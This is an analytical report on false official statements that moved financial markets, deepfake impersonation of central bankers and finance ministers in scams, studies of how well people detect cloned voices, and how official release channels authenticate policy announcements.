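Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just below $48,000 after the false post, then fell to around $45,200 after the denial (Richer, 2024, *25-year-old arrested in SEC social media hack that spiked Bitcoin price*). The rise was only about 2.7%, probably because many investors already expected the SEC to approve the funds, which it did the next day. The fall was about twice as large and left bitcoin 3% below its starting price. Some traders may have taken the denial as a sign that approval was less likely, although the SEC had said only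 that it had not approved the funds yet.

The intruder needed little technical skill. Prosecutors accused Eric Council Jr., a 25-year-old from Alabama, of using a fake identity card to persuade a phone shop to give him a SIM card for the phone number linked to the account. Whoever held the number could reset the account's password. A second login check might have stopped this, but SEC staff had asked X to switch it off in July 2023 because they were having trouble logging in, and did not switch it back on until after the attack.

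### A misquoted adviser, April 2025

The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025 did not require forgery or hacking. US shares were falling sharply that Monday because President Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on many countries the week before. At about 8:30 a.m. in New York, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether Trump would consider pausing the tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied that the president would decide what he would decide.

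According to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*, an account called Hammer Capital, with just over 1,100 followers, made the earliest post claiming that Trump was considering a tariff pause for every country except China, at about 10:11. A minute later, traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. At about 10:13, the claim was repeated by an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. CNBC put the claim on air, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC.

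The supposed confirmations relied on one another. *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'* (Jones, 2025) found that the Walter Bloomberg post cited Reuters, Reuters cited CNBC and, by Michigan Public's account, CNBC's analysts were reacting to Walter Bloomberg. The two accounts do not quite agree, so the order of events is unclear. A trader who saw all three would have counted three sources, but none of them had anything from Hassett beyond that morning's interview.

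Jones reports that the Dow recovered from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then fell back to a loss of 629 after the White House called the reports fake news, reversing more than half of the 2,500-point rise. A government account on X also posted the video of Hassett's actual remarks. Neither source gives the exact time of the White House's denial.

Dow Jones Market Data estimated that share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. That window opens three minutes before the earliest post that reporters found, so the headline may not have caused all of the swing. Somebody may have spread the rumour earlier in private messages, which would fit the claim by Hammer Capital's owner that it came from "trading desks". Shares may also have started rising for another reason, which the headline then seemed to explain. CNBC said it aired the unconfirmed claim while "chasing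 the news of the market moves", so the price move helped to persuade a newsroom that the story was true.

The headline misreported what Trump's adviser had said, and anyone could have checked it against the interview, which had been public for about 100 minutes. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries other than China, which was close to what the headline had described.

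### A fake resignation letter, July 2025

On 22 July 2025 an image of a fake letter circulated on X in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, appeared to resign as of the close of business that day. Trump had repeatedly criticised Powell, so a resignation would have been surprising but not absurd. US senator Mike Lee was among those who shared the letter, according to Axios' *Mike Lee shares, then deletes fake resignation letter by Fed chair* (2025).

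Lead Stories concluded in *Jerome Powell Did NOT Write a July 22 Federal Reserve Resignation Letter* (2025) that the letter was most likely made with AI. The main clue was the Fed seal at the bottom, which mixed real letters with meaningless ones. The Fed's website also carried no announcement and still listed Powell as chair on 23 July. Checking the website is more dependable than examining the seal, because a forger could have pasted in the genuine seal, which Lead Stories itself got from Wikimedia Commons, a free image library.

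It is unclear whether the letter moved prices. Lead Stories examined whether it was genuine, not how markets reacted, and a senator's mistake does not show that any trader acted on the letter. To measure an effect, a researcher would need to know the minute the letter first spread widely and the prices of interest-rate futures and the dollar just before and after.

This is also the only one of the six cases in which AI probably produced the fake, and it was a picture of a letter. None of the six involved a voice clone or a deepfake video, so they leave open whether synthetic speech or video of an official has ever measurably moved a market. (Investment scams that use governors' faces have a different purpose, which is to take money from individual savers.)

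### A cabinet secretary's mistake, March 2026

On 10 March 2026, a post on US energy secretary Chris Wright's own X account announced that the US Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, but no escort had taken place. The United States was ten days into a war with Iran that had nearly stopped oil exports through the strait, the narrow outlet from the Persian Gulf. A spokesperson later told the news agency AFP that Energy Department staff had put the wrong caption on a video, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

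The post stayed up for about 25 minutes according to investingLive's *US Energy Sec removes video saying the US Navy escorted a tanker* (2026), but roughly ten according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Newswav. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, denied the escort at a briefing, and Bloomberg had reported her denial by 3:01 p.m. in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026). Deleting the post did not tell traders who had already seen it that it was false, so they had to wait for a denial or guess.

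Oil fell sharply that day, but some reports attribute too much of the fall to the post. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) links the post to the whole 19% drop in US crude, measured from Monday's settlement price (the official closing price for futures) of $94.77 a barrel to the day's low of $76.73. Prices were already falling before Wright's account posted. Trump had suggested that the war might end soon, and US crude had touched $84.43 in early trading, 11% below Monday's settlement, according to Argus Media's *Crude futures drop below $90/bl* (2026).

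Other news was pushing prices down that afternoon. The head of the International Energy Agency, which coordinates its member countries' emergency oil reserves, had called an emergency meeting, and the G7 countries had asked the agency to plan for a release of stocks. Sprague Energy's *Oil Market Extends Selloff as War De-Escalation Hopes Shake Supply Fears* links the $76.73 low to this news first and describes the post as adding further pressure. A stock release and a reopened strait would both lower the price by putting more oil on the market, so the two effects are hard to separate.

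The size of the rebound once traders knew there had been no escort gives a rough estimate of the post's effect. US crude rose back above $85 after the deletion and the denials, according to Oninvest's *WTI crude oil down 19%, Brent below $82* (2026), and settled at $83.45, according to InvestmentNews' *Oil rollercoaster as a proclamation and a deleted message fuel volatility* (2026). The rebound from the low was therefore at least $8.27 at its peak and $6.72 at settlement. If the correction caused the whole rebound, the post accounted for roughly $7 to $8 of the day's $18 fall, or 7% to 9% of Monday's price.

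This estimate is too high if part of the rebound came from traders deciding that the news about emergency stocks had pushed the price down too far, and too low if some traders kept expecting naval escorts to begin soon. investingLive, which followed the price as it happened, wrote that the market had "mostly retraced" the move after the post, which is consistent with a temporary effect of about this size.

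Traders had some reason to doubt the post. Earlier that day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the military was only starting to study whether it could escort tankers, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). Checking who had issued the post would not have exposed the mistake, because the account was genuine. Two days later Wright took "full ownership" and said he would review the department's future posts himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wright Says He Takes 'Full Ownership' for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026).

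### The cases compared

In the cases with usable timings, the false statement stood for roughly 8 to 25 minutes before its victim or author corrected or deleted it. That is slow compared with the market's reaction to a scheduled Fed statement, where about nine-tenths of the extra price activity comes within ten minutes. Most of the price moves reversed, but this did not compensate people who had traded at the wrong price, such as the investors who sold Vinci shares.

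The price moves depended on what traders already believed as well as on how convincing the falsehood was. A false announcement of an approval that investors were expecting moved bitcoin by less than 3%, while a false report of an accounting scandal that nobody expected cut a large company's shares by 18%. Other comparisons of percentages across the cases are risky, because a single company's shares normally move much more than a broad index, and oil was unusually volatile in March 2026.

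Six cases also cannot show how often false statements reach markets or how much damage they usually do. The list probably overstates the typical effect, because people remember and investigate the statements that moved prices. Fakes that were caught within a minute, or deleted after moving a price slightly, usually leave no public record. The list could also miss the most successful fakes, if someone made money on a false rumour that nobody traced. Only one of the six imitated a central banker, and it is the only one without a measured price effect, so these cases provide little direct evidence about how interest rates or currencies would respond to a convincing fake governor.

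In the table, the time to correction starts when the false statement first reached the public. The share reversed is the portion of the peak price move that had reversed by the later price given in the reports.

| Case | Kind of falsehood | Minutes to correction | Peak move | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, April 2013 | Account takeover | A few; exact time not reported | Dow down 1% | All, about six minutes after the tweet |
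| Vinci, November 2016 | Forgery | 8 | Shares down 18.28% | About four-fifths by the close |
| SEC, January 2024 | Account takeover | 15 on the chair's account, 31 on the hijacked one | Bitcoin up 2.7% | All; it then fell 3% below its starting price |
| Tariff pause, April 2025 | Misquotation | Not reported | Dow up about 2,500 points | More than half |
| Powell letter, July 2025 | Forgery, probably AI-made | Not reported | Not established | Not established |
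| Tanker escort, March 2026 | Official's own mistake | 10 or 25 to deletion; denial later | US crude down 19% on the day, perhaps 7 to 9 points of it because of the post | 37% of the day's fall by settlement; most of the post's own effect |

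## Which officials are most exposed to synthetic impersonation?

None of the six market cases involved a cloned voice, but criminals have been sending AI-generated voice messages in officials' names since at least 2023, and scammers were putting a central bank governor's face into adverts by early 2024. Their targets range from members of the US cabinet to the governor of the Central Bank of Malta, so officials can be targets even if they have little influence on world markets. Whether a fake could move prices depends on many factors besides its quality.

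### Five factors

An official's exposure depends on how much clean audio of their speech is public, how far their words move prices, how often they speak off schedule, how quickly their institution can deny a fake, and whether platforms and voice-cloning firms block imitations.

A few seconds of speech are now enough to clone a voice, so a deputy governor with one lecture online is about as easy to copy as a Fed chair with a decade of press conferences. Long exposure matters mainly because it makes a voice familiar to listeners. Footage of officials' faces is no harder to collect. Ng (2024), in *Strategic Control of Facial Expressions by the Fed Chair*, downloaded the Fed's press conferences from YouTube and, working alone, made a deepfake that replaced Janet Yellen's face with Jerome Powell's.

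The effect on prices varies far more from one official to another. The Fed chair's answers to reporters can move shares worldwide, while a finance minister mostly moves one country's currency and bonds, and a securities regulator may move a single asset. Circumstances matter as well as rank, which is why Bateman worried more about emerging markets and countries already in crisis than about mature economies.

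An official who speaks only at announced times gives a forger few opportunities, because a clip from any other time looks suspicious. The Fed chair comes fairly close to speaking only on schedule. Byun and colleagues count about two speeches a month by Fed chairs since 1995, and the Fed lists them in advance. Ministers and presidential advisers do not keep to such a schedule. Traders could believe the false tariff headline and the false claim of a tanker escort partly because US officials often make news in interviews and on social media.

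A denial works best when it comes quickly and reaches the people who heard the fake. A central bank with press officers on duty can post one within minutes, but a ministry may first have to find the minister, and a small institution may have nobody at work while markets in another time zone are open. The content of the fake also matters, because an official can disprove a fake resignation announcement by turning up for work but cannot so easily disprove a fake "leaked" recording.

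Blocking has been a weak protection so far. In January 2024 a magician earned $150 for cloning President Joe Biden's voice with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. The clone was used in a phone message telling Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, which reached an estimated tens of thousands of voters, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The political consultant behind the message was later fined $6 million and the phone company $1 million. Voice-cloning firms can refuse to copy well-known people, but a forger can avoid that restriction by running a downloaded model on a laptop. Social media companies can still stop a fake from spreading, although several of the scams below appeared on their platforms, at least one as a paid advert.

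### Governors in investment scams

Between February 2024 and August 2026, central banks in at least nine countries warned the public about fakes that impersonated their governor or staff or misused the bank's name.

The simplest impersonations show a central bank governor recommending an investment. On 5 February 2024 the National Bank of Romania warned of a video that copied the face and voice of its governor, Mugur Isărescu. A spokesperson said it had run on Facebook as paid advertising, according to Central Banking's *Head of Romania’s central bank ‘deepfaked’ by scammers*. Central Banking's *Romanian governor targeted by new deepfake* reports that fraudsters later used his image again, in imitation newspaper and social media content promoting an automated trading platform. In March 2025 the Central Bank of Sri Lanka found deepfakes of its governor, Nandalal Weerasinghe, endorsing schemes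 with "extraordinary financial returns", according to Central Banking's *Sri Lanka’s governor is latest to feature in deepfake scam*.

Some scams also exploit a journalist's credibility. In June 2024, scammers in Luxembourg used a fake video of a television reporter describing an "important project" from the central bank that promised viewers at least €7,000 a week. German dialogue and unnatural mouth movements revealed the fake, according to Central Banking's *Luxembourg governor becomes victim of deepfake attack*.

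Other fraudsters invent a quarrel to make people click. The Bank of Greece warned of false articles in which its governor, Yannis Stournaras, clashes with well-known journalists, and said that fraudsters were using the same story in other euro-area countries, according to Euro2day's *False articles with deepfake images of Yannis Stournaras*. To Vima reported that in videos the bank denounced in February 2026, Stournaras talks to reporters who urge viewers to pay a small charge to join a platform promising large returns. In Britain, images on X in June 2026 showed the politician Nigel Farage fighting the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, in a television studio, and in one image pulling a gun on him, according to *Bank of England warns of AI deepfake scams featuring Nigel Farage* (Croft, 2026). The posts led to an article about a trading scheme that would supposedly turn £250 into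 £1 million in 11 weeks.

A scammer can also use a central bank's authority without impersonating anyone who works there. In Brunei in July 2026, fraudsters impersonated a senior government official and claimed that their investment product met the central bank's standards, according to Xinhua's *Brunei central bank warns public against AI-generated scam videos* (2026).

The remaining warnings are less specific. In August 2024 the Bank of Italy warned of videos that copied the faces and voices of people from financial authorities, including its own, according to VareseNews' *Banca d'Italia* (2024). It warned again in 2026 about fakes of its governor, Fabio Panetta. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the coverage. Deepfakes of "various Central Bank Governors", including Malta's Alexander Demarco, have become more common online, according to the Central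 Bank of Malta's *Warning* (2026). Bank Negara Malaysia, the country's central bank, told the public not to be fooled by deepfake adverts of its governor, according to The Star's *Bank Negara warns public over deepfake ads impersonating Governor* (August 2026).

Six of the nine central banks described an offer to invest. Those of Italy, Malta and Malaysia described scams or adverts in more general terms. None of the nine reported a fake rate decision or other false policy news.

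This suggests that fraudsters choose governors because savers trust them, not because traders follow them. Malta and Luxembourg use the euro, so neither country's governor sets interest rates alone, and faking either one would be a poor way to manipulate the bond market. Scams are also easier than market manipulation. A scammer can leave an advert up for weeks and needs only a few viewers to believe it and send money. Someone who fakes a rate decision has to fool professionals before the denial arrives, and has to trade beforehand to profit, which leaves records that investigators can search. This difference is enough to explain why scams dominate, so the record doesn't show that governors are hard to imitate convincingly.

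The record may also be lopsided, because a central bank has more reason to warn savers about scams than to publicise a fake policy clip that traders dismissed at once. But a fake that moved a major currency would have been hard to miss, so the lack of a known case is fair evidence that such attempts have been rare or ineffective. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because scammers can already imitate governors and would only need to change the script.

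### Fakes sent to one person

Some impersonators target individuals. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages since April, often to current and former officials and their contacts. After starting a conversation, the impersonators sent a link, supposedly to continue it on another messaging platform, that gave them access to the victim's accounts.

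By December the FBI had traced the impersonation campaign back to 2023. According to its notice *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the impersonators had posed as White House and cabinet-level officials, members of Congress and senior state officials. They discussed trade and security negotiations, offered meetings with the president, or said the victim was being considered for a company's board. Then they asked for money, passport copies, introductions, or a code that would copy the victim's contact list to the impersonator's device. Canadian authorities issued a similar warning in the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025).

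These campaigns could affect markets in two ways, although the FBI reported neither. An impersonator could get into an official's account and publish a false statement from it, as the intruder at the SEC did. An impersonator could also get a real official to talk about trade negotiations and learn something worth trading on. In that case there would be no public statement for anyone to check or deny.

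The theft in Singapore shows that forgers can now stage an entire video meeting of officials. The victim received a WhatsApp message, supposedly from the secretary to the cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the fake call also included the president, a cabinet minister, Canada's foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, and representatives of the investment firm BlackRock and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank. The impersonators briefed one another on the Strait of Hormuz. A fake lawyer then persuaded the victim to transfer S$4.9 million. Beltran reported that Wong did not know about the scam for a time.

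The police noticed that lips and speech did not match, that the background was distorted around a half-hidden Zoom logo, and that all the sound came from one participant's account. The sound had a single source because the forgers had recorded everything in advance. Recorded officials cannot answer an unexpected question, but a guest has little chance to ask one during a series of briefings. The fake prime minister's closing remarks even acknowledged the victim's attendance.

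A forger could stage the same meeting for a fund manager and hint that a central bank was about to support its currency. The manager might immediately trade on the supposed leak. The central bank would not know about the meeting, so it would have no reason to deny anything.

### A finance minister and a spliced speech

On 7 August 2025, Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, spoke at a science and industry convention in Bandung. A video then spread in which she appeared to call teachers a burden on the state. Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) reports that on 19 August she wrote on Instagram that the video was a deepfake hoax spliced together from clips of her speech. The Indonesian National Police's *Finance Ministry Denies Minister Sri Mulyani Called Teachers a State Burden* (2025) reports that her ministry called it both a deepfake and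 a misleading cut of real remarks.

The denial came 12 days after the speech, although the video may have circulated for only part of that time. The denial did not end the argument. VOI's *The Real Burden Of The State Is Corruptors, Not Teachers* accepted that the video was a hoax but insisted that the government did regard teachers as a burden. Denying the exact words left critics free to say that the fake reflected the minister's real opinion. A central bank would face the same problem if a forger had its governor say bluntly what many people already suspected the governor thought.

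On 31 August mobs looted her house twice while she and her family were away, The Jakarta Post's *‘Please respect my privacy’* (2025) reported. President Prabowo Subianto replaced her on 8 September. The rupiah fell more than 1% at one point and shares weakened, according to IntelliNews' *From World Bank to patriotic homecoming in Indonesia* (2025).

The evidence does not support blaming the video for all this. Economic grievances had started the protests, which turned into rioting and looting after police killed a bystander, according to Asia News Network's *Indonesia's finance minister Sri Mulyani ousted in major reshuffle*. Fortune (2025) reported that Prabowo and the minister had also clashed over the budget, where she favoured restraint and he wanted to spend more. The video probably added to the anger against her, but nobody has measured by how much. The market reaction is better evidence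 of exposure, because investors sold the rupiah when she left and might well have sold it on a convincing fake resignation.

Experiments suggest that a denial may repair only part of the damage. PsyPost described a study in which viewers thought less of a politician after watching a deepfake, even when they realised it was fake. This happened mostly among people who had liked the politician beforehand, and a second viewing made the effect worse among American participants.

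The office stayed a target after she left. In June 2026 the ministry had to disown a deepfake of her successor, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, urging people to register for grants (Nugraha, 2026, *Video of Minister Purbaya Urging Public to Register for Grant Assistance*). In November 2025, Greek Finance Minister Kyriakos Pierrakakis sued the unidentified operators of a Facebook page over a video in which he seemed to endorse high-yield investments (AI Incident Database, *Greek investors*).

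### Can audiences tell?

The FBI advises people who receive a suspicious message to listen closely to tone and word choice, although it adds that clones can sound nearly identical to the real person. The experiments give little support to the advice to listen for these cues.

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from their recorded answers to two prompts each. In one test, 304 people heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They weren't told that some voices were synthetic, just as most people aren't when they hear a fake. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of genuine recordings of one person, 83% of pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, and 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. Tang and Groh's celebrity clones passed less often, but so did the genuine recordings in their experiment.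 In both experiments, a clone passed about five-sixths as often as the real voice.

Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones, and did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. A forger would therefore do best with a short, scripted announcement, such as a rate decision.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested clones made from about four minutes of each speaker's recordings. The 50 listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the genuine recordings to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later experiment with a wider mix of voices, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the real and the cloned recordings, which may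 have taken away useful clues. But they collected these results in October 2024, and cloning has improved since.

The study's most worrying result for a central bank is that good fakes can make listeners doubt real voices. Listeners called 81% of the genuine recordings human when the researchers mixed them with generic AI voices, which most listeners found easier to spot. When the researchers mixed the same recordings with good clones, a different group of listeners called 62% of them human. As fakes of governors multiply, listeners may also doubt a genuine emergency message.

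In Bhatti and colleagues' small experiment on scam calls, listeners also often gave wrong answers with moderate to high confidence. They took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written filler words into the AI's script. Brief training may not help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a little practice changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech, but they still could not tell it from real speech.

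Barrington and colleagues cite earlier work in which people told genuine political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time. Those people could see the speaker as well as hear the voice, and most already knew the politicians. A trader watching a familiar central bank chair on video has the same advantages. A forger can take away the view of the speaker by playing a cloned voice over stock footage of the central bank's building.

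Being able to recognise a fake matters less if investors don't use that ability. *Short and Synthetically Distort* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on how retail investors (people investing their own savings) respond to deepfake financial news. In the first two, investors reacted more strongly to audio and video fakes the more realistic they were. In the third, participants asked for an intuitive investment judgement responded strongly to good and poor fakes alike. Those asked to analyse whether the news was credible recognised the less realistic fakes but struggled with the more realistic ones.

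So telling people to stop and think works mainly against poor fakes, which are becoming rarer. The participants were not professionals, who have better sources to check, and were not watching a live price. A falling price could make a professional more sceptical or more hurried, and these experiments cannot show which.

A voice or face may also make a false statement less persuasive than expected, relative to text. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* tested political deepfakes that a first-year undergraduate made with simple online tools, comparing them on 443 people with the same falsehoods as text and as synthetic audio. The videos planted false memories and in some cases cut stated intention to vote for a politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. This fits Emett and colleagues' findings if amateur videos persuade about as well as text and very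 realistic ones persuade better.

Fakes could also erode trust in central banks even if they don't move market prices. Iacob is studying this in *Countering the Invisible Threat*, using surveys of 500 people each in France and Romania and interviews at both countries' central banks and the European Central Bank.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

People cannot reliably tell real voices from synthetic ones, so newsrooms and trading firms might rely on detection software. They could trust its alarms less if few of the clips they check are fake.

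Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine clips. A newsroom runs 1,000 clips through it, and one of them is fake. The detector will probably catch that one, but it will also flag about 20 of the 999 genuine clips. The chance that any given alarm is right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02 × 999) = 0.95 / 20.93 ≈ 0.045

or about 5%. If 500 of the 1,000 clips are fake, the same detector correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 10, so about 98% of its alarms are right.

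In general, the odds that a flagged clip is fake are the odds before the test multiplied by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5, so an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only when more than about one clip in 48 is fake. The table also includes an average human listener, based on the results of Barrington and colleagues. People caught 61% of clones and wrongly rejected 33% of genuine clips, so a listener's judgment that a clip is fake multiplies the odds by less than two.

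| Share of clips that are fake | Detector's alarms that are right | Listener's alarms that are right | Clips the detector passes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 50 | 49% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 65% | 5% |

The last column shows the opposite problem. Where fakes are common, the detector's alarms are reliable, but about one in twenty of the clips it approves is fake.

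The right starting share of fakes depends on where a clip comes from. For video from a central bank's own live feed, it is tiny, and nearly every alarm will be false. If an anonymous account posts a surprise rate cut on a morning with no meeting, and the bank's website shows nothing, the share may well be above one half before anyone runs the software. The detector is therefore most useful after a trader has checked the source, the calendar and the bank's website, because an alarm is then more likely to be right. A newsroom that runs it on everything will get about 20 false alarms for every real one, and its journalists may soon ignore them, as Bloomberg's did with the red warnings on emails from unknown senders.

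The calculation is harder in an emergency. Real officials are then more likely to say startling things at odd hours, so the usual signs of a fake are less reliable, and ignoring a genuine statement would do the most harm. The 95% figure is also optimistic when the forger is careful, because a forger can test each attempt on any publicly available detector and release only a version that passes.

### Comparing six kinds of official

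No researcher has measured exposure across offices. The table and the ranking that follows are inferences from the five factors and the cases so far, and some entries are little more than informed guesses. The column on blocking is based on the assumption that platforms and voice-cloning firms protect the best-known people first.

| Official | Public recordings | Effect on prices if people believe the fake | Off-schedule speech | Speed of denial | Blocking of copies |
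|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed chair | Hours of clean video | Largest, and worldwide | Little | Minutes | Most likely |
| Other Fed rate-setters | Plenty | Usually modest | Frequent | Minutes to an hour | Less likely |
| Finance minister | Plenty | Large for the country's currency and bonds | Constant | Hours, sometimes days | Uneven |
| Small country's governor | Enough | Small abroad, possibly severe at home | Occasional | Slow outside office hours | Least likely |
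| Securities regulator | Enough | Large for one company or asset | Occasional | Minutes if staff control the account | Less likely |
| Statistics office | Little that traders would recognise | Large, but only for its figures | Almost none | Minutes | Hardly relevant |

A finance minister is probably the most exposed of the six to a fake that people believe for long enough to do damage. Ministers speak constantly and without notice, including on subjects where surprises are normal, such as taxes, borrowing and their own future in the job. Political opponents will spread an embarrassing clip without checking it, and may distrust the denial as well.

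A fake of the Fed chair could do the most damage, but it would probably be exposed the soonest, because thousands of people follow the chair's every appearance and reporters would call the Fed at once. Most of the danger would come in the first minute or two, before the Fed denied the statement, and the losses would fall on those who reacted fastest. The danger may last a little longer under Kevin Warsh because the Fed gives less guidance.

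A forger might do better impersonating a regional Fed president than the chair. Regional presidents speak at business lunches and give interviews, and fewer traders know their voices. A slightly surprising remark from one of them is ordinary, so nobody would rush to check it. The gain would be small, because each has at most one vote on rates, but a forger could repeat the trick with different officials, and some of the fakes might never be discovered.

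A small country's central bank governor is more exposed when the country is in financial trouble. In quiet times, scammers would mostly use a fake to steal from savers, as they did in most of the nine countries. During a bank run or currency crisis, a fake clip of the governor admitting that a bank had failed could lead depositors to withdraw their money within hours, and those withdrawals can cause the bank to fail. The central bank may have only a few press staff, and a platform based abroad may take longer to act on its complaint. If market conditions are already bad, this governor could be more exposed than a finance minister in a calm, rich country.

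Regulators and statistics offices are less exposed to voice cloning than to other attacks. The false announcement that bitcoin funds had been approved came from the SEC's real account, and impersonating its chair would have added little. Regulators announce news through written decisions, so an attacker is more likely to forge a document or steal a password.

The same is even more true of a statistics office. Few traders would recognise a chief statistician's voice, and the programs that trade on a jobs figure read the number within milliseconds and do not process speech. To exploit these programs, a forger would have to corrupt the data feed or imitate the web page that supplies the figure.

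## What does a fixed release channel prove, and how has it failed?

With a fixed release channel, a central bank publishes each decision first on one named website at a time it has announced, and news agencies and the bank's own social media accounts only repeat it. A trader who sees a rate cut reported on X can check the website before acting.

The SEC's version of this rule is unusually clear. After an intruder took over its X account in January 2024, the SEC stated that it does not announce its actions on social media and that its posts only amplify announcements on its website. A decision like the one the intruder faked would appear first on the site and then in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Anyone who knew this could have quickly rejected the post by checking the site. Bitcoin rose anyway, so some traders either did not know the rule or did not apply it.

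Other authorities have looser rules. When the Central Bank of Malta warned about deepfakes in August 2026, it told the public that its official communications appear on its website and official social media channels. That is enough for a saver checking whether an advert is genuine. But if an intruder hijacked one of the accounts, the false post would be on an official channel, and readers would have no rule for deciding whether to trust the account or the website.

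Finding a decision on the website is strong evidence that it is genuine, unless someone has broken into the site. Not finding it there is weaker evidence that it is fake, because the page may be a few seconds late, the trader's browser may be showing an old stored copy, or the site may have crashed under heavy traffic.

### What a secure connection proves

The website check depends on the encrypted connection that browsers use for almost every site. When the trader opens the central bank's site, the server sends a certificate, a signed record of which public key belongs to that web address. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. The server then signs fresh data from the current connection with the matching secret key, which an impostor without the key could not do. The browser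 and the server also agree on a temporary key that only they share. They use it to encrypt the page and attach a check code to each piece, so that the browser notices if anyone changes the page on its way.

The trader now knows that the page came unaltered from a server authorized to answer for that address, but not whether the address belongs to the central bank. Anyone who controls a lookalike domain, as the Vinci forgers did, can get a valid certificate for it. The connection also doesn't show who put the page on the server, or whether they meant to publish it yet.

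The machine that serves an official web page may not belong to the authority. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official but independent economic forecaster, paid a US company, WP Engine, to host its website. WP Engine used Cloudflare, which keeps copies of web pages on servers around the world, according to *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Visitors to the OBR's address therefore received copies from Cloudflare, with which the OBR had no contract as far as the NCSC knew.

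The proof also lasts only as long as the connection. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and a copied paragraph or downloaded clip keeps no proof of where it came from. Even a complete recording of the encrypted exchange would not prove the source to somebody else, because the trader's browser holds the same temporary key as the server, and she could have used it to make the check codes herself. Anyone who receives a copy has to check it against the website, whereas a signed file would carry its own proof.

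### How the Fed releases a rate decision

The Fed's meeting on 8 and 9 December 2026 is a convenient example of the usual sequence.

1. The blackout on officials' public remarks begins on 28 November, the second Saturday before the meeting.
2. Shortly before the release, accredited reporters receive the statement in a lock-up, a closed room from which they cannot transmit anything, so that they can prepare their stories.
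3. At 2:00 p.m. the Fed publishes the statement on its website and reconnects the room, and the news agencies' headlines go out at the same moment.
4. At about 2:30 p.m. the chair begins the press conference.

The Federal Reserve (2013) fixed the times of the statement and press conference in March 2013. The lock-up in this form dates from October 2013, and the Fed was still using it in February 2019, according to ForexLive's *There has been no change in time for the publication* (2019). ForexLive warned readers that the main points would reach them more slowly than usual because the Fed had cancelled the lock-up for that day's minutes.

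Many traders therefore first see a decision in a headline by a reporter who read the statement early. The Fed's website is mainly useful for checking that headline.

Kevin Warsh may change parts of this sequence. In his Jackson Hole speech of 28 August, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) argued for "a quieter Fed, more purposeful in its communications". He was objecting to forward guidance, meaning hints about future rate decisions. He thinks that markets then rely on the Fed's hints while the Fed relies on market prices, so both can miss new developments. His remark did not concern forgery or release procedures.

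His changes could still affect both. His first rate statement as chair had 132 words, down from 341 in April, The Commercial Record reported, and a short text is easier to compare with a suspect copy. He also set up a task force that could revise or abolish the statements, forecasts, speeches and press conferences, according to American Banker's *Talk less, smile more*. Without a regular press conference, forgers would lose the setting where a fake clip of the chair looks most natural. But the chair would still have to explain decisions somewhere, perhaps at less predictable times.

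### How the Bank of England does it

The Bank of England follows a similar sequence. Its rate-setters keep quiet before a meeting, and the Bank publishes the decision on its website at a fixed time, normally noon. The press conferences for its main reports start half an hour after publication.

The other rules come from a 2020 review of its procedures. The Bank of England (2020) said it would continue to give accredited reporters early access to its two most sensitive publications, the Monetary Policy Report and the Financial Stability Report, in a "lock-in". It stopped sending journalists embargoed copies of speeches and other publications, except in crises, because it thought better technology had increased the risk of a leak. The text of a speech now goes on the website when the speaker begins, so a listener can compare a clip with the official words almost at once.

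The Bank releases some market data through several channels, and one may be a fraction of a second faster than another. It promised to tell users which is likely to be the fastest. That is more realistic than claiming that everything appears in one place first, because no two channels are exactly simultaneous at trading speed.

### Leaks and forgeries

These procedures have failed through leaks and forgeries. In a leak, genuine news gets out early, and some people can trade on it before everyone else. The leaked document passes an authenticity check because it is authentic. In a forgery, false news appears in a place that people trust. If it appears on the official site or account, it passes the check, which covers only where a statement was published.

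| Case | Kind | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
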